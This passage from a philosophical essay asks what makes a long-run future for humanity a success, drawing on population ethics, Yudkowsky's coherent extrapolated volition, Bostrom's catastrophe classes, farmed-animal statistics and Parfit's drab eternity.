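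She does see a use for adding some descriptive content. Suppose a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. This might lose as much expected value as extinction would. Since no realistic threat looks like this, researchers can require that the loss be permanent, to concentrate on the cases that worry them. But they choose such conditions based on their own beliefs about what is valuable and what is likely. Someone with different beliefs may find that the new definition leaves out the cases that matter most.

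### Whether more people make a future better

Even if everyone accepted Greaves's definition, they would still need a way to compare futures with different numbers of people. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main theories in population ethics, the field that studies this problem. On the total view, one future is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. On critical-level views, an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a fixed threshold, and a life below the threshold makes the world worse even if it is worth living. Person-affecting views are attempts to capture the idea that making people happy is good but creating happy people is neutral.

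Two possible futures start with the same 10 billion people, who live at a wellbeing level of 80. In the short future, they have no descendants. In the long one, they are followed by a trillion people at level 5, where 0 is the point at which life becomes worth living. In this example, the critical level is 10, and the person-affecting view counts only people who exist in both futures. The totals are in billions of units.

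| View | Short future | Long future | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 × 80 = 800 | 800 + 1,000 × 5 = 5,800 | The long future is better |
| Critical-level | 10 × (80 − 10) = 700 | 700 + 1,000 × (5 − 10) = −4,300 | The short future is better |
| Person-affecting | 800 | 800 | They are equally good |

The end of humanity is thus far worse than its survival on the first view, better on the second, and neither better nor worse on the third. Modest changes to the example would alter these verdicts. If the later people lived at level 20, the long future would also be better on the critical-level view. If the first 10 billion people had to give up one unit each to make the later lives possible, the short future would be better on the person-affecting view.

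The critical-level view also affects the definition of existential catastrophe. If survival would bring the long future, then on that view humanity's future is worth less than extinction. The right-hand side of Greaves's inequality becomes negative, and even an event that changes nothing would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and accepts that anyone who denies this will need a different benchmark. Some people do deny it, for instance because humans inflict suffering on animals.

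Each of the three views has consequences that are hard to accept. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any future, however wonderful, there is a better one in which a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. Critical-level views avoid this, but they can imply that it is better to add one person whose life is not worth living than to add several people whose lives are worth living. With a threshold of 10, for example, adding one person at level −20 makes the world worse by 30 units, while adding ten people at level 5 makes it worse by 50.

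The person-affecting view in the table has a problem with three options, because its ranking of two futures can depend on whether the third is available. Suppose the later trillion people could live at level 50 instead of 5. If the short future is also available, these people don't exist in every option, so the view doesn't count them and all three futures tie. If the short future is ruled out, the same people exist in both remaining options, and level 50 is much better. A different version of the view counts only people who actually exist at some time. Suppose two futures contain entirely different people, who are blissful in one and just getting by in the other. This version ranks the worse-off future higher if that is the one that happens, which is awkward for anyone who wants a ranking that doesn't depend on which future happens.

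Nobody has found a theory without serious problems, and a series of impossibility theorems helps explain why. Each takes a list of plausible requirements, such as avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, and proves that no ranking of futures can meet them all. Some philosophers respond by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, arguing that people find it repugnant because of biases, such as difficulty grasping very large numbers.

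Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on the Earth for another billion years, there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. This calculation depends on assumptions close to the total view. On a person-affecting view, the missing future lives would not count as a loss. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024) concludes that the effective altruism movement probably spends far too much on reducing existential risk if such views are true, and that it spends far too little if they are false.

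One proposal is to weight each theory by one's confidence in it. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours the choices of the total and critical-level views, even for people who think those views unlikely. In the example above, someone with 10% confidence in the total view and 90% in the person-affecting view would prefer the long future by 500 billion units, if the two theories' units are comparable. But the total view favours the long future by exactly as much as the critical-level view opposes it, so someone equally confident in both would get no guidance from them.

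### Whether anything is simply good

All of these theories assume that one outcome can be simply better than another. Peter Geach attacked this assumption in *Good and Evil* (1956). A red car is both red and a car, but a big flea is big only for a flea, since it is still a small animal. Geach argued that "good" works like "big", so something can be a good knife or a good doctor but cannot be simply good.

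Judith Jarvis Thomson extended the criticism in *Normativity* (2008). She held that whatever is good is good in some way, such as good for somebody or good for use in some task. We can work out what a good toaster would be from what a toaster is. We can't do this for pebbles, and the history of the universe looks more like a pebble in this respect. Richard Kraut, in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), allows that we can talk about simple goodness but doubts that it gives anyone a reason to act. Pain is bad for the person who feels it, which is already reason enough to relieve it, so adding that it is also bad absolutely seems to count the same thing twice.

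A defender can answer Geach that people do say "it's good that the earthquake missed the city", without calling anything good of its kind. Critics will reply that the speaker means good for the residents. Ordinary speech won't settle this, so a case from population ethics is more useful. Suppose everyone in one future is blissful, everyone in another is in torment, and nobody would exist in both. The first is plainly better, yet it is not better *for* anyone than the second, at least if we cannot compare a person's life with never existing.

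Kraut could reply that the first future contains lives that are good for those who live them, and that this is reason enough to choose it. That seems right, but it concedes much of what the impersonal-good account needs. Weighing such reasons across everyone who might live gives us a ranking of futures that doesn't depend on who is judging, whether or not we call it goodness. The puzzles also remain, because, as Greaves reports, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved versions of the impossibility theorems that concern what one ought to choose and don't use the idea of a better outcome.

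The objection is much stronger against Moore. Nobody lives in his beautiful world, so it cannot be good for anyone, and a ranking based on what is good for people cannot place it above the heap of filth. Those who accept Kraut's argument can keep an impersonal ranking of lives, but they have to give up the idea that something can have value without being good for anyone.

### Whether evolution undermines value judgments

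Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) concerns how anyone could know facts about value that are independent of our attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures that cared for their young left more descendants than those that didn't, which helps explain why nearly everyone thinks they should look after their children. A realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent facts.

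If evolution shaped our values without any relation to the facts about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led us to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist might reply that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the facts about value, but biologists can explain the same attitudes more simply. Caring for children helped people to reproduce whether or not it was objectively good, so the explanation does not need facts about value.

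Some realists accept that evolution did not track value but deny that our attitudes could match the evaluative truth only by coincidence. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Since selection pushed our ancestors towards attitudes that helped them survive, those attitudes would tend to match the truth. Street objects that replies of this kind assume an evaluative claim of the sort in dispute. The assumption is especially unhelpful here, because one of the questions about the long-run future is whether survival is good in itself.

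Sidgwick had already considered attempts to discredit moral beliefs by explaining their origins. He maintained that nobody had shown that his basic principles had causes that would make them false. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer developed this defence in 2012. They argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but would hardly have selected for concern for the good of every stranger. The principle of impartiality is therefore more likely to be a product of reason.

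This defence may save the principle of impartiality, but that principle doesn't settle which future is best, because it requires only that everyone's good count equally and leaves open what that good consists of. To specify it, people appeal to the badness of pain or the value of love and beauty, and evolution has plainly shaped their feelings about all of these. Street can also argue that people reasoned their way to impartiality from evolved attitudes.

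Street's argument does not show that impersonal value does not exist. A realist could accept all of it and conclude that some futures are better than others but humans are poorly placed to know which. Street thinks it more plausible that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

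## Success as a match between an outcome and a set of values

If value depends on people's attitudes, anyone who calls a future a success should be able to say whose attitudes they mean. McShea derives the same requirement from the word "success" alone, which is a term of praise and so implies a standard. A biologist who only wants to report that a quantity has risen can call the rise a trend, and McShea suspects that people who call it a success instead want to make it sound good.

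Success at tennis also depends on values. The rules determine who wins a match, but they can't determine whether winning is what matters about a career. Roger Federer won often, yet someone who calls him successful might be thinking of his courtesy and sportsmanship. Venus Williams inspired people of colour to take up tennis, and continued to do so when she won less.

McShea then imagines a species that spreads by squandering resources and destroying its competitors, depleting its surroundings and leaving the world less diverse. He stipulates that it finds a way to keep expanding despite using up resources. Evolution has favoured this species, but he thinks many people would feel uneasy about calling it successful, and that unease must come from their own values.

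### Six sources of a standard

The political philosopher Robert McShea listed six "value bases", or possible sources of a standard: God, nature, reason, culture, the individual and human nature. Daniel McShea rejects most of them as guides to evolutionary success. Nobody has a reliable way to learn what God prefers. Reason fails because, as David Hume argued, no value follows logically from any set of facts. Nature, as far as we know, has no values.

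If success is judged by an individual's values, it is whatever each person says it is, and their answer can change within minutes. McShea compares this to *The Taming of the Shrew*, in which Petruchio insists that the sun is the moon, then changes his mind and makes his wife agree both times. A culture's values are more stable, but researchers who equated success with advanced technology would have no answer to a culture that prized simplicity and considered technology a failure.

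McShea keeps human nature as the basis for values, so success is what humans generally approve of. He thinks cultures differ mostly in how they understand situations, and much less in what they feel once they understand them. A foreigner who doesn't know what a flag means may be baffled by a crowd singing to one, but the foreigner's own people are moved by other symbols of a shared heritage. This standard still depends on the species. If black widow spiders could talk, they would disagree with us about how to treat mates, and no principle would settle the disagreement.

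McShea also allows nature to have values in a metaphorical sense. A biologist can ask what evolution tends to promote instead of what nature values, and he puts this kind of "value" in quotation marks. This is the same as the measured-outcome account.

Human nature is hard to apply as a standard. Using resources efficiently might keep many people happy for a long time but might also restrict what people can do with their lives, and McShea doubts that we know ourselves well enough to say which mixture we would like best. He recommends abstract standards, such as health instead of income, because people everywhere are more likely to accept them. But abstract standards are easier to agree on partly because they leave out what people disagree about. Almost everyone favours health, for example, but that doesn't help us choose between two futures in which everyone is healthy.

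McShea's case against reason as a basis for values is weaker than it looks, because he uses "reason" to mean strict logical entailment. Sidgwick thought impartiality was self-evident and never claimed to deduce it from facts. McShea admits that his arguments against God, nature and reason are cursory, because he doesn't expect anyone to defend these bases in a discussion of evolutionary success. But in discussions of the long-run future, many people do defend the idea that reason can discover what is good.

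### Whether the standards can be combined

One purpose of McShea's list is to catch people who switch standards mid-argument, for example by counting human population growth as success and then citing rising happiness as further support.

He holds that no further fact settles a conflict between two bases, and that a theory resting on both fails wherever they conflict. He also holds that success by one standard is not evidence of success by another, or even relevant to it.

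The claim about evidence goes too far. Population growth doesn't logically imply anything about happiness, but it can still be evidence about it. Suppose population and happiness had risen or fallen together in 80 of 100 past societies. Learning that a population was growing would then give some reason to think its members were getting happier. The writer's mistake is to treat growth and happiness as the same achievement.

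One can also combine standards without contradiction by fixing a rule in advance. For example, a future might count as a success only if its population lasts a million years and most people in it approve of their lives. Under this rule, a future in which the population lasts but the people are wretched is clearly a failure. Desmond similarly requires success to be both sustainable and desirable.

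Robert McShea observed that people who appeal to several bases at once end up relying on "men of good will" to reconcile them, so that good will becomes the only real basis. He could say the same of a rule that combines survival and approval, since somebody had to choose the rule, and chose it because they cared about both. That seems right, but it makes the ban on combining bases much less restrictive than it sounds, because the one ultimate basis can still give weight to survival, numbers or anything else that people care about.

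Even if two standards are incommensurable, some futures can still be compared. Suppose that future X scores 8 for persistence and 7 for human approval, Y scores 6 and 5, and Z scores 9 and 2. X is better than Y by both standards, so we can rank X above Y without weighing one standard against the other. Ranking X and Z does require weighing them, because Z scores higher for persistence and X scores higher for human approval.

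McShea holds that no evidence could show which basis is correct, and that people should choose one to suit their purpose. His own purpose requires a knowable and stable standard, so he favors human nature. But over thousands of years, people might change what humans approve of, and then the standard would depend on which humans one asked.

### Whose values might be meant

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines people in the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. But Yudkowsky thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

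Whether the two centuries after 1800 were a success for America depends on whose values we use. We could use our own, as a historian writing today would. We could ask the people who live in that future, and most Americans in 2000 would have preferred their own time to 1800. We could ask the people alive in 1800, when the forecast is made, many of whom defended slavery. Or we could ask what those people would have thought if they had known more and reflected carefully. They might then have dropped their objection to interracial marriage.

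Yudkowsky's *2-Place and 1-Place Words* distinguishes two ways of using a word and illustrates them with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "Twin Earth", a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid people drink there is not H<sub>2</sub>O. Twin Earth has water if "water" means whatever clear liquid a planet has, but not if it means the substance we have here.

"Success" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that an outcome fits the values of whoever is alive at the time, or that it fits the values the speaker holds now. Changing people's values can turn a failure into a success only in the first sense.

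### Coherent extrapolated volition

In his essay, Yudkowsky tries to define idealised values for humanity as a whole. He wrote it to answer the practical question of what the builders of a superintelligent AI should have it do. The builders could write down their favourite moral principles, but he thought they deserved no more say than anyone else and would leave out most of what people care about.

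Yudkowsky begins with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what the man would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, a man plans a murder and says that it will protect others, though his real motive is hatred. He also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the plan would horrify him once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky does not count it as part of the man's volition.

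The coherent extrapolated volition of humanity is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer, to the extent that our wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky expects problems with this, including "spread" (the extrapolation is unpredictable), "muddle" (a person's wishes contradict each other), and "distance" (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person it came from).

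A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might override a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement here is not a majority vote. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, Yudkowsky would stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but he would not fill people's lives with it. If we judged futures by extrapolated values under these rules, we would be better at identifying disasters than at choosing between good outcomes.

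Someone still has to decide whose volitions to extrapolate. Yudkowsky starts with the people now alive and lets their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He also declared his essay obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused a starting procedure, which could later rewrite itself, with a description of a pleasant world. He kept the idea only as a starting procedure.

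A later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that the AI should leave things alone where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. It should stop other machines from turning people into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose, but it should not impose a pizza topping. If no wishes agreed, the designers would probably have chosen a bad method of extrapolation. This advice assumes that a good method would find substantial agreement, which has to be checked against evidence about how far human values converge.

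The method of combining people's wishes can matter as much as the wishes. Arbital mentions Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain over decisions. In the original version, if the delegates fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023. Suppose that 99% of delegates would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone, while 1% would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. Without a deal, the majority can expect

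0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than a future worth nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources in exchange for not doing harm, and the majority would be better off accepting. So a future could match humanity's "combined" values while giving almost everyone nothing.

### Why idealisation may not give one answer

Even one person may have more than one possible set of idealised values. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, contrasts humans with a robot whose goal is written in its program. One could correct the robot's beliefs without changing its goal. Human values are a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits, so an idealising procedure has to make them coherent as well as correct mistakes, and there is no independent answer to check the result against.

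Full information is the obvious place to start, but a person who had it would be very different from a well-read version of themselves. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith understands. He is inclined to make a world of happy puppies, which the being tells him would be a dreadful mistake. By construction, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced the being. He still has to decide whether that process would enlighten him or replace him with an alien.

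Much smaller changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether their idealised self reads it. They would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel but insight afterwards.

People could choose their own procedure for idealising their values, but they may be undecided about that too, or prefer a procedure that protects their ignorance. Asking which procedure they would choose after idealisation is circular. For example, a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could easily approve of the brainwashing. Having more copies of oneself check each step for longer doesn't end the regress, because a larger panel is always possible.

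Carlsmith still sees some use in idealisation. Different procedures might converge, and even if they don't, hardly any plausible version of him would devote itself to eating bricks. A person can rely on a ranking of two futures when every defensible procedure agrees on it. If the procedures disagree, Carlsmith thinks people have to choose which of their possible selves to trust, and so partly create the standard instead of discovering it.

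### Engineered approval

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, a world state grows people in bottles, conditions them from infancy to like the work it has planned for them, and gives them a drug for any remaining discontent. Suppose a population rates a future like this 2 out of 10 by its own values, even allowing for how contented everyone in it would be. Planners then engineer people to approve of it, and these new inhabitants rate the same future 9 out of 10.

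| Values used | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The original population's | 2 | The future fails, however much its inhabitants like it |
| The inhabitants' | 9 | The future succeeds, and engineering people is a way to succeed |
| Both groups', weighted equally | 5.5 | Engineering raises the score, but less |
| Everyone's, one vote each, with 10 billion original people and 1 trillion inhabitants | 8.9 | Whoever creates the most people sets the standard |
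| The original population's, idealised | Depends on the procedure | It stays at 2 if reflection confirms their objections and rises if it removes them |

The future is the same in both cases, and its score rises from 2 to 9 only because the values used to judge it are different. Similarly, 2 degrees Celsius and 36 degrees Fahrenheit are about the same temperature on different scales. To say whether things got better, we need to compare two outcomes by the same values. If the old society scored 5 by the original values and 3 by the engineered ones, the change was a loss of 3 points by the original values and a gain of 6 by the engineered ones.

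Using the inhabitants' values also makes manipulation look efficient. Suppose planners could use 100 units of resources to build a society that scored 9 without changing anyone's values, or use 10 units to engineer approval of the bad one. By the inhabitants' standard, the results are equally good, so planners who chose the better society wasted 90 units.

That is not a decisive reason to use the original values, because always favouring earlier values would also mean rejecting changes that most people now regard largely as moral progress. Many people in the America of 1800 might have given the America of 2000 a score of 2, while its inhabitants gave it 9. These scores are identical to those in the earlier case, where most people regard the change of values as manipulation.

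Yudkowsky asks whether people today should have a veto over the future. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone broad-minded who would look at the outcome an AI was about to produce and answer only yes or no. But he is sure that even a very good future would contain something that would horrify people today, so a judge who trusted their own horror might reject it.

Another repair is to fix the standard at the time of speaking but let it include what the speaker would conclude on reflection. On Arbital's account of "right", what is right, as a given person uses the word, depends on their extrapolated volition at that time, and altering their brain afterwards would not change it. The engineers then gain nothing, because the original population's verdict stays the same, and the Americans of 1800 could still have been mistaken by their own standard. But the inhabitants can fix their standard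 in the same way and still call their future a success. The repair prevents manipulation from changing the meaning of anyone's verdict, but it gives no way to choose between the two groups' verdicts.

A more ambitious repair separates good changes of values from bad ones. Arbital suggests counting a change as an improvement if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Conditioning infants involves none of these, whereas arguments and evidence contributed to the abolition of slavery. This test fits most people's judgments of the two cases, and it is the most useful repair available.

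Influence may be manipulative even if it works through arguments and contains no lies, as with Carlsmith's novel. He also considers treating influence as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as conditioning would. But people grow attached to whatever home town they have, and few regard that as brainwashing. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation therefore depends partly on prior views about which ways of forming values are acceptable, so it also depends on whose views are used.

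### Letting individuals choose

Some writers on human enhancement impose no shared standard of success. Desmond calls their ideal "techno-libertarian success" and defines it as "the realization of maximal individual choice by means of progress in enhancement technology". One person might choose a sharper memory and another a drug that helps a marriage last. The state would neither require nor forbid such enhancements, as long as they harmed nobody else. Because only the individual's choice matters, even a short and miserable life would count as a success if the person autonomously chose it.

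This ideal seems to pass both of Desmond's tests. It is desirable because people get what they want, and its supporters hope to make it sustainable by enhancing people's concern for other species and future generations. Desmond objects that people who pursue their own wellbeing end up competing for status, and that much of what they would enhance is valuable only in comparison with what others have.

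His main example is height. American regulators allow growth hormone for healthy children whose height is more than about 2.25 standard deviations below average, roughly the shortest 1%. Being this short carries no physical health risk, but taller people tend to earn more, and others tend to see them as better leaders. If every child grew ten centimetres taller, there would still be a shortest 1%.

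To illustrate the incentives, suppose that being taller than one's peers is worth 3, being shorter is worth −3, and treatment itself is worth −1. If other families abstain, a family gains 2 by treating its child. If the others treat theirs, the family loses 1 by treating and 3 by abstaining. Treatment is the better choice either way, so every family chooses it and ends up at −1, although all would have been at 0 if none had. Desmond adds that parents who fear lifelong discrimination against their child are hardly choosing freely, and that people become less able to ignore height as they gain the power to choose it.

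Defenders reply that many competitions benefit the community and that technology could encourage these while suppressing the wasteful ones, for instance by making high-status people more inclined to serve others. Desmond asks who would decide which competitions are wasteful. Silencing a speaker may protect the public from hate speech or a leader from a rival. Guardians with the authority to decide would fit poorly with a system meant to let people run their own lives.

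A defender could do without guardians. All the families in the example prefer universal abstention to universal treatment, so they could choose to bind themselves by agreement. The agreement would need wide participation and some enforcement, which libertarians might not accept for families that refused to sign. Still, Desmond's objection works against adding up the choices people make separately about their own bodies and children, but not against a standard based on what they want for their society as a whole. Desmond himself wants to judge communities as well as individuals, for example by whether high status goes to the people who benefit the group most.

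Desmond also denies that technology could abolish competition for status. Even if machines made everything else abundant, he argues, people would disagree, and somebody's preferences would have to prevail. He supports this with a rough version of Arrow's theorem, in which a group choosing among three options needs a kind of dictatorship to avoid deadlock. Arrow proved something narrower, that no method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of conditions unless one person's preferences always win. Groups can give up one of the conditions, as they do when they vote by awarding points, or they can draw lots. The power to decide is scarce, as Desmond says, but it need not go to whoever has the highest status.

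He puts less emphasis on another problem, which may be harder to avoid. If people's choices set the standard and technology changes what people choose, each enhancement changes the standard for judging it. For example, parents who select a child's temperament also select some of the values the child will later use to judge their decision.

### The charge of relativism

Critics of the value-relative account say that it leaves people unable to condemn anything. McShea makes this complaint about judging by cultural values. If a culture ritually maims its members, he says, anyone who judges this way has to concede that the practice is right for that culture.

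Calling a practice "right for them" can mean that it fits their values, which an opponent can verify and admit. It can also mean that outsiders should accept the practice, but that doesn't follow from its fitting their values. An outsider who hates cruelty may hate it everywhere, even where the victims approve. The value-relative account doesn't require anyone to adopt the values of the people they judge. For example, Fred can learn that the monster rates women by a different function and keep using his own.

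People can also act on a standard without thinking it is the only one. A member of the original population can resist the planners because the future they are building scores 2 by his values. If he hears that its inhabitants will give it 9, he learns something about them, but he has a reason to stop resisting only if he cares about approval produced in that way.

If a planner prizes stability over freedom, knows all the facts and is perfectly consistent, an antirealist who resists him can oppose him but cannot say that he has made a mistake. Moral realists want to be able to say that, and they regard giving it up as a serious loss. The loss would matter less in an argument with the planner, because a realist who tells him that freedom is objectively better still has to explain why, and would probably describe what the conditioned people are missing, as an antirealist would.

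## Survival without achievement, and achievement without survival

Survival usually comes with most of the other things people want from a future, so people's standards of success seldom conflict in ordinary life. They conflict when a population survives without those other things, as farmed animals already do, or has them but dies out.

### Chickens and cattle

Sentient Media, using United Nations data, reports that about 27.6 billion chickens are alive at any one time, more than three for every human. Cattle make up 38% of the weight of all mammals and humans 36%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Wild mammals, including whales, make up 5%. Poultry account for 71% of the weight of all birds, but this figure is less certain because two methods of estimating the total weight of wild birds gave 5 million and 24 million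 tonnes. The lower estimate would put the poultry share at 86% and the higher at 56%.

Farm animals reached this position quickly. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals in the 1850s weighed about 200 million tonnes in total, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. Since then, the weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 70% and the weight of domesticated mammals has risen by about 400%, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, whose researchers led the study.

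Most of these animals live on factory farms, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023). Green Queen cites an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any one time, are factory-farmed. Chickens grow so fast that after six weeks many struggle to stand and spend most of their time lying down, according to Our World in Data's *Around the world, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens get killed* (2024). Farmers typically take calves from their mothers soon after birth, which distresses both. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* counts 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, mostly chickens.

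By numbers and biomass, the chicken is very successful. Someone who holds the measured-outcome account but dislikes this verdict could choose a different measure. Wilson's definition of dominance includes control over biomass and energy, and chickens control very little, since people decide what the birds eat and when they die. The chicken population is also fragile. Chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks, so most of the population could disappear within months if people stopped eating them.

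These replies lower the chicken's score but don't address why most people hesitate to call it successful. Birds that were just as lame and sick but fed and defended themselves would pass the tests of control and robustness, even though their lives would be no better.

On the impersonal-good account, whether the record chicken population is a success depends on what the birds' lives are like for them. If an average life is bad on balance, each extra chicken makes the world worse. If an average life is just worth living, then on the total view the same population is a considerable good. Nobody knows exactly where that line lies for a chicken, but the life of a bird that can barely stand probably falls below it.

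On the value-relative account, the system succeeds for a company that wants cheap meat and fails for someone who cares how animals live. Chickens have wants too, such as avoiding pain, but presumably none of them cares how many chickens there are, so anyone who counts their numbers as success is using a standard that chickens don't share.

### Bostrom's four classes

Something similar could happen to people. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom sorts catastrophes into four classes, using a milestone he calls technological maturity. At that point, productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

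- In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never gets there.
- In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed, for instance by building an economy without conscious beings.
- In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

Humans could survive in all but the first.

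The permanent subsistence that Greaves describes after a nuclear war would be a case of stagnation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people farm by hand for a million years at a wellbeing level of 5, just above the point where life becomes worth living. Without the disaster, 10 billion people would have lived at level 80 for the same million years. The two futures are equally successful if success is measured by how long humanity lasts. On the total view, the first contains 500 trillion units of wellbeing and the second 800 quadrillion, so the disaster destroys more than 99.9% of the value and is almost as bad as extinction, even though all the survivors' lives are worth living.

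It matters that the loss is permanent. A collapse followed by a thousand years of poverty and then a full recovery would be horrific for those who lived through it, but it would take up only about a thousandth of the million years.

Bostrom's milestone of technological maturity is open to question because a society that stopped developing new technology would count as stagnating even if its people lived very happily. He uses the milestone because a civilisation without mature technology could realise only a small part of the value open to it, which is persuasive if value grows with population and capabilities. But people who prize a simple life would see no catastrophe in a happy society that stagnated, and someone who cares mainly about average wellbeing might see only a small one.

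The lasting totalitarian regime among Greaves's examples could be better than subsistence or much worse. Suppose it rules 10 billion people for a million years. If their lives are at level 5, this future contains a hundred times as much wellbeing as the subsistence one, because it has a hundred times as many people. If fear and forced labour push their lives to −5, the total is −50 quadrillion, which is worse than extinction, and every additional century makes it worse. A measure of success that counts only people and years would score both cases the same.

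The tyranny could belong to any of the three classes in which people can survive. A regime that froze technology would cause permanent stagnation. One that developed technology fully and used it to keep control would be a flawed realisation, and one that seized a flourishing, technologically mature civilisation would bring about its ruination. The classes are based on when and how the future went wrong, and don't measure how bad the result is. By the regime's own values, nothing may have gone wrong, since it achieved the order and permanence it wanted.

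### Muzak and potatoes

The subsistence farmers and the regime's subjects suffer hardship, so it is easy to see why someone would refuse to call their survival a success. The judgment is harder when nobody suffers. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986, Parfit (2004) imagined choosing between two futures for himself. In the "Century of Ecstasy", he would live another hundred years of extremely high quality. In the "Drab Eternity", he would live forever with nothing bad in his life, but the only good things would be potatoes and muzak, a bland background music. He preferred the century and believed it would be a better life.

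If we add up the value of each day, a drab eternity is better than a century of ecstasy. If a day of ecstasy is worth a thousand drab days, the century is worth 100,000 drab years, and the eternity lasts longer than that. Making the ecstasy a million times better only means that the eternity takes longer to overtake it. Parfit avoided this conclusion by denying that the values of the two lives lie on one scale. He thought that each drab day had some value, but that no number of them could be as good for him as the century of ecstasy.

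Many people who would choose the century over an eternity of potatoes would give it up for an eternity of merely very good days, so his preference doesn't imply that a short, splendid life is always better than an endless one. The case suggests that below some level of quality, more time adds too little to make up for what is missing.

Parfit then asked whether the same is true of whole outcomes. He imagined a series of changes, each of which costs the best-off people a little and gives much more to an equally large group of worse-off people. Each change seems to be an improvement, yet the series ends with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The world also loses the best things in life one by one, starting with Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona. A perfectionist, in his sense, can stop the series by saying that a change is for the worse if it destroys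 one of the best things, even when the people affected gain overall. The perfectionist has to say this near the start, because by the end the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*, and nobody would deny people great benefits to save that.

In one variation, everyone in the enormous population enjoys one of the best experiences once, and the rest of life is muzak and potatoes. Parfit still found it hard to believe that this was better than ten billion excellent lives, but he found it less repugnant. So the original version seems to trouble people partly because the best things have vanished from the world entirely.

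Parfit had serious doubts about perfectionism. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. If enough of the slightly lesser music can always make up for losing the better, these small steps lead all the way to muzak. A perfectionist therefore has to hold that at some step, no amount of something nearly as good would make up for the loss. Protecting the best things also can't always take priority over preventing great suffering. The view seemed to him "at times, crazy", but he could see no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

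The comparison between one life and a civilisation is also imperfect. Someone who turns down the Drab Eternity gives up only his own later years. In a drab civilisation, each life belongs to a different person, who has no century of ecstasy to look back on and for whom a drab life is better than none.

### Dying out, and having fewer children

In the reverse case, a civilisation of a billion people lasts only 500 years, whereas horseshoe crabs have existed for almost a million times as long. The people end poverty and disease, work out the history of the universe and make music as good as any that has existed. Then a nearby star explodes, which they could not have prevented, and kills them all.

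The total view, like the measure of persistence, ranks these people's history well below that of the subsistence farmers. At a wellbeing level of 90, their history contains 45 trillion units of wellbeing, while the farmers' million years contain 500 trillion, about eleven times as much. A perfectionist would rank the two the other way round. Both rankings are claims about what is good in itself, so someone who accepts the impersonal-good account still has to decide whether survival or accomplishment matters more.

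Someone can consistently call this civilisation's history magnificent, compared with no civilisation having existed, and its end a catastrophe, compared with the longer history it might have had. Many disagreements about whether a dead civilisation "succeeded" probably arise because people are comparing it with different things.

People can also fail badly on the biological measure, the number of copies of their genes, by choosing to have few children. Danaher (2017), in *Building a Postwork Utopia*, notes that fertility has fallen across the developed world while life expectancy has risen. A million people will have about 56,000 descendants in the tenth generation if each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, compared with 9.3 million if each is a quarter larger.

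The members of the first group need not have failed at anything they tried to do. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for their children, which used to be enough to produce many descendants, but few people want as many descendants as possible. A couple who spend their careers on medical research and never try to have eight children have not failed by raising two. Still, a group that keeps shrinking will eventually disappear, and the couple might care about that for reasons that have nothing to do with their genes. For example, there is little reason to do medical research if there will be no patients.

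### Scheffler on living before the end

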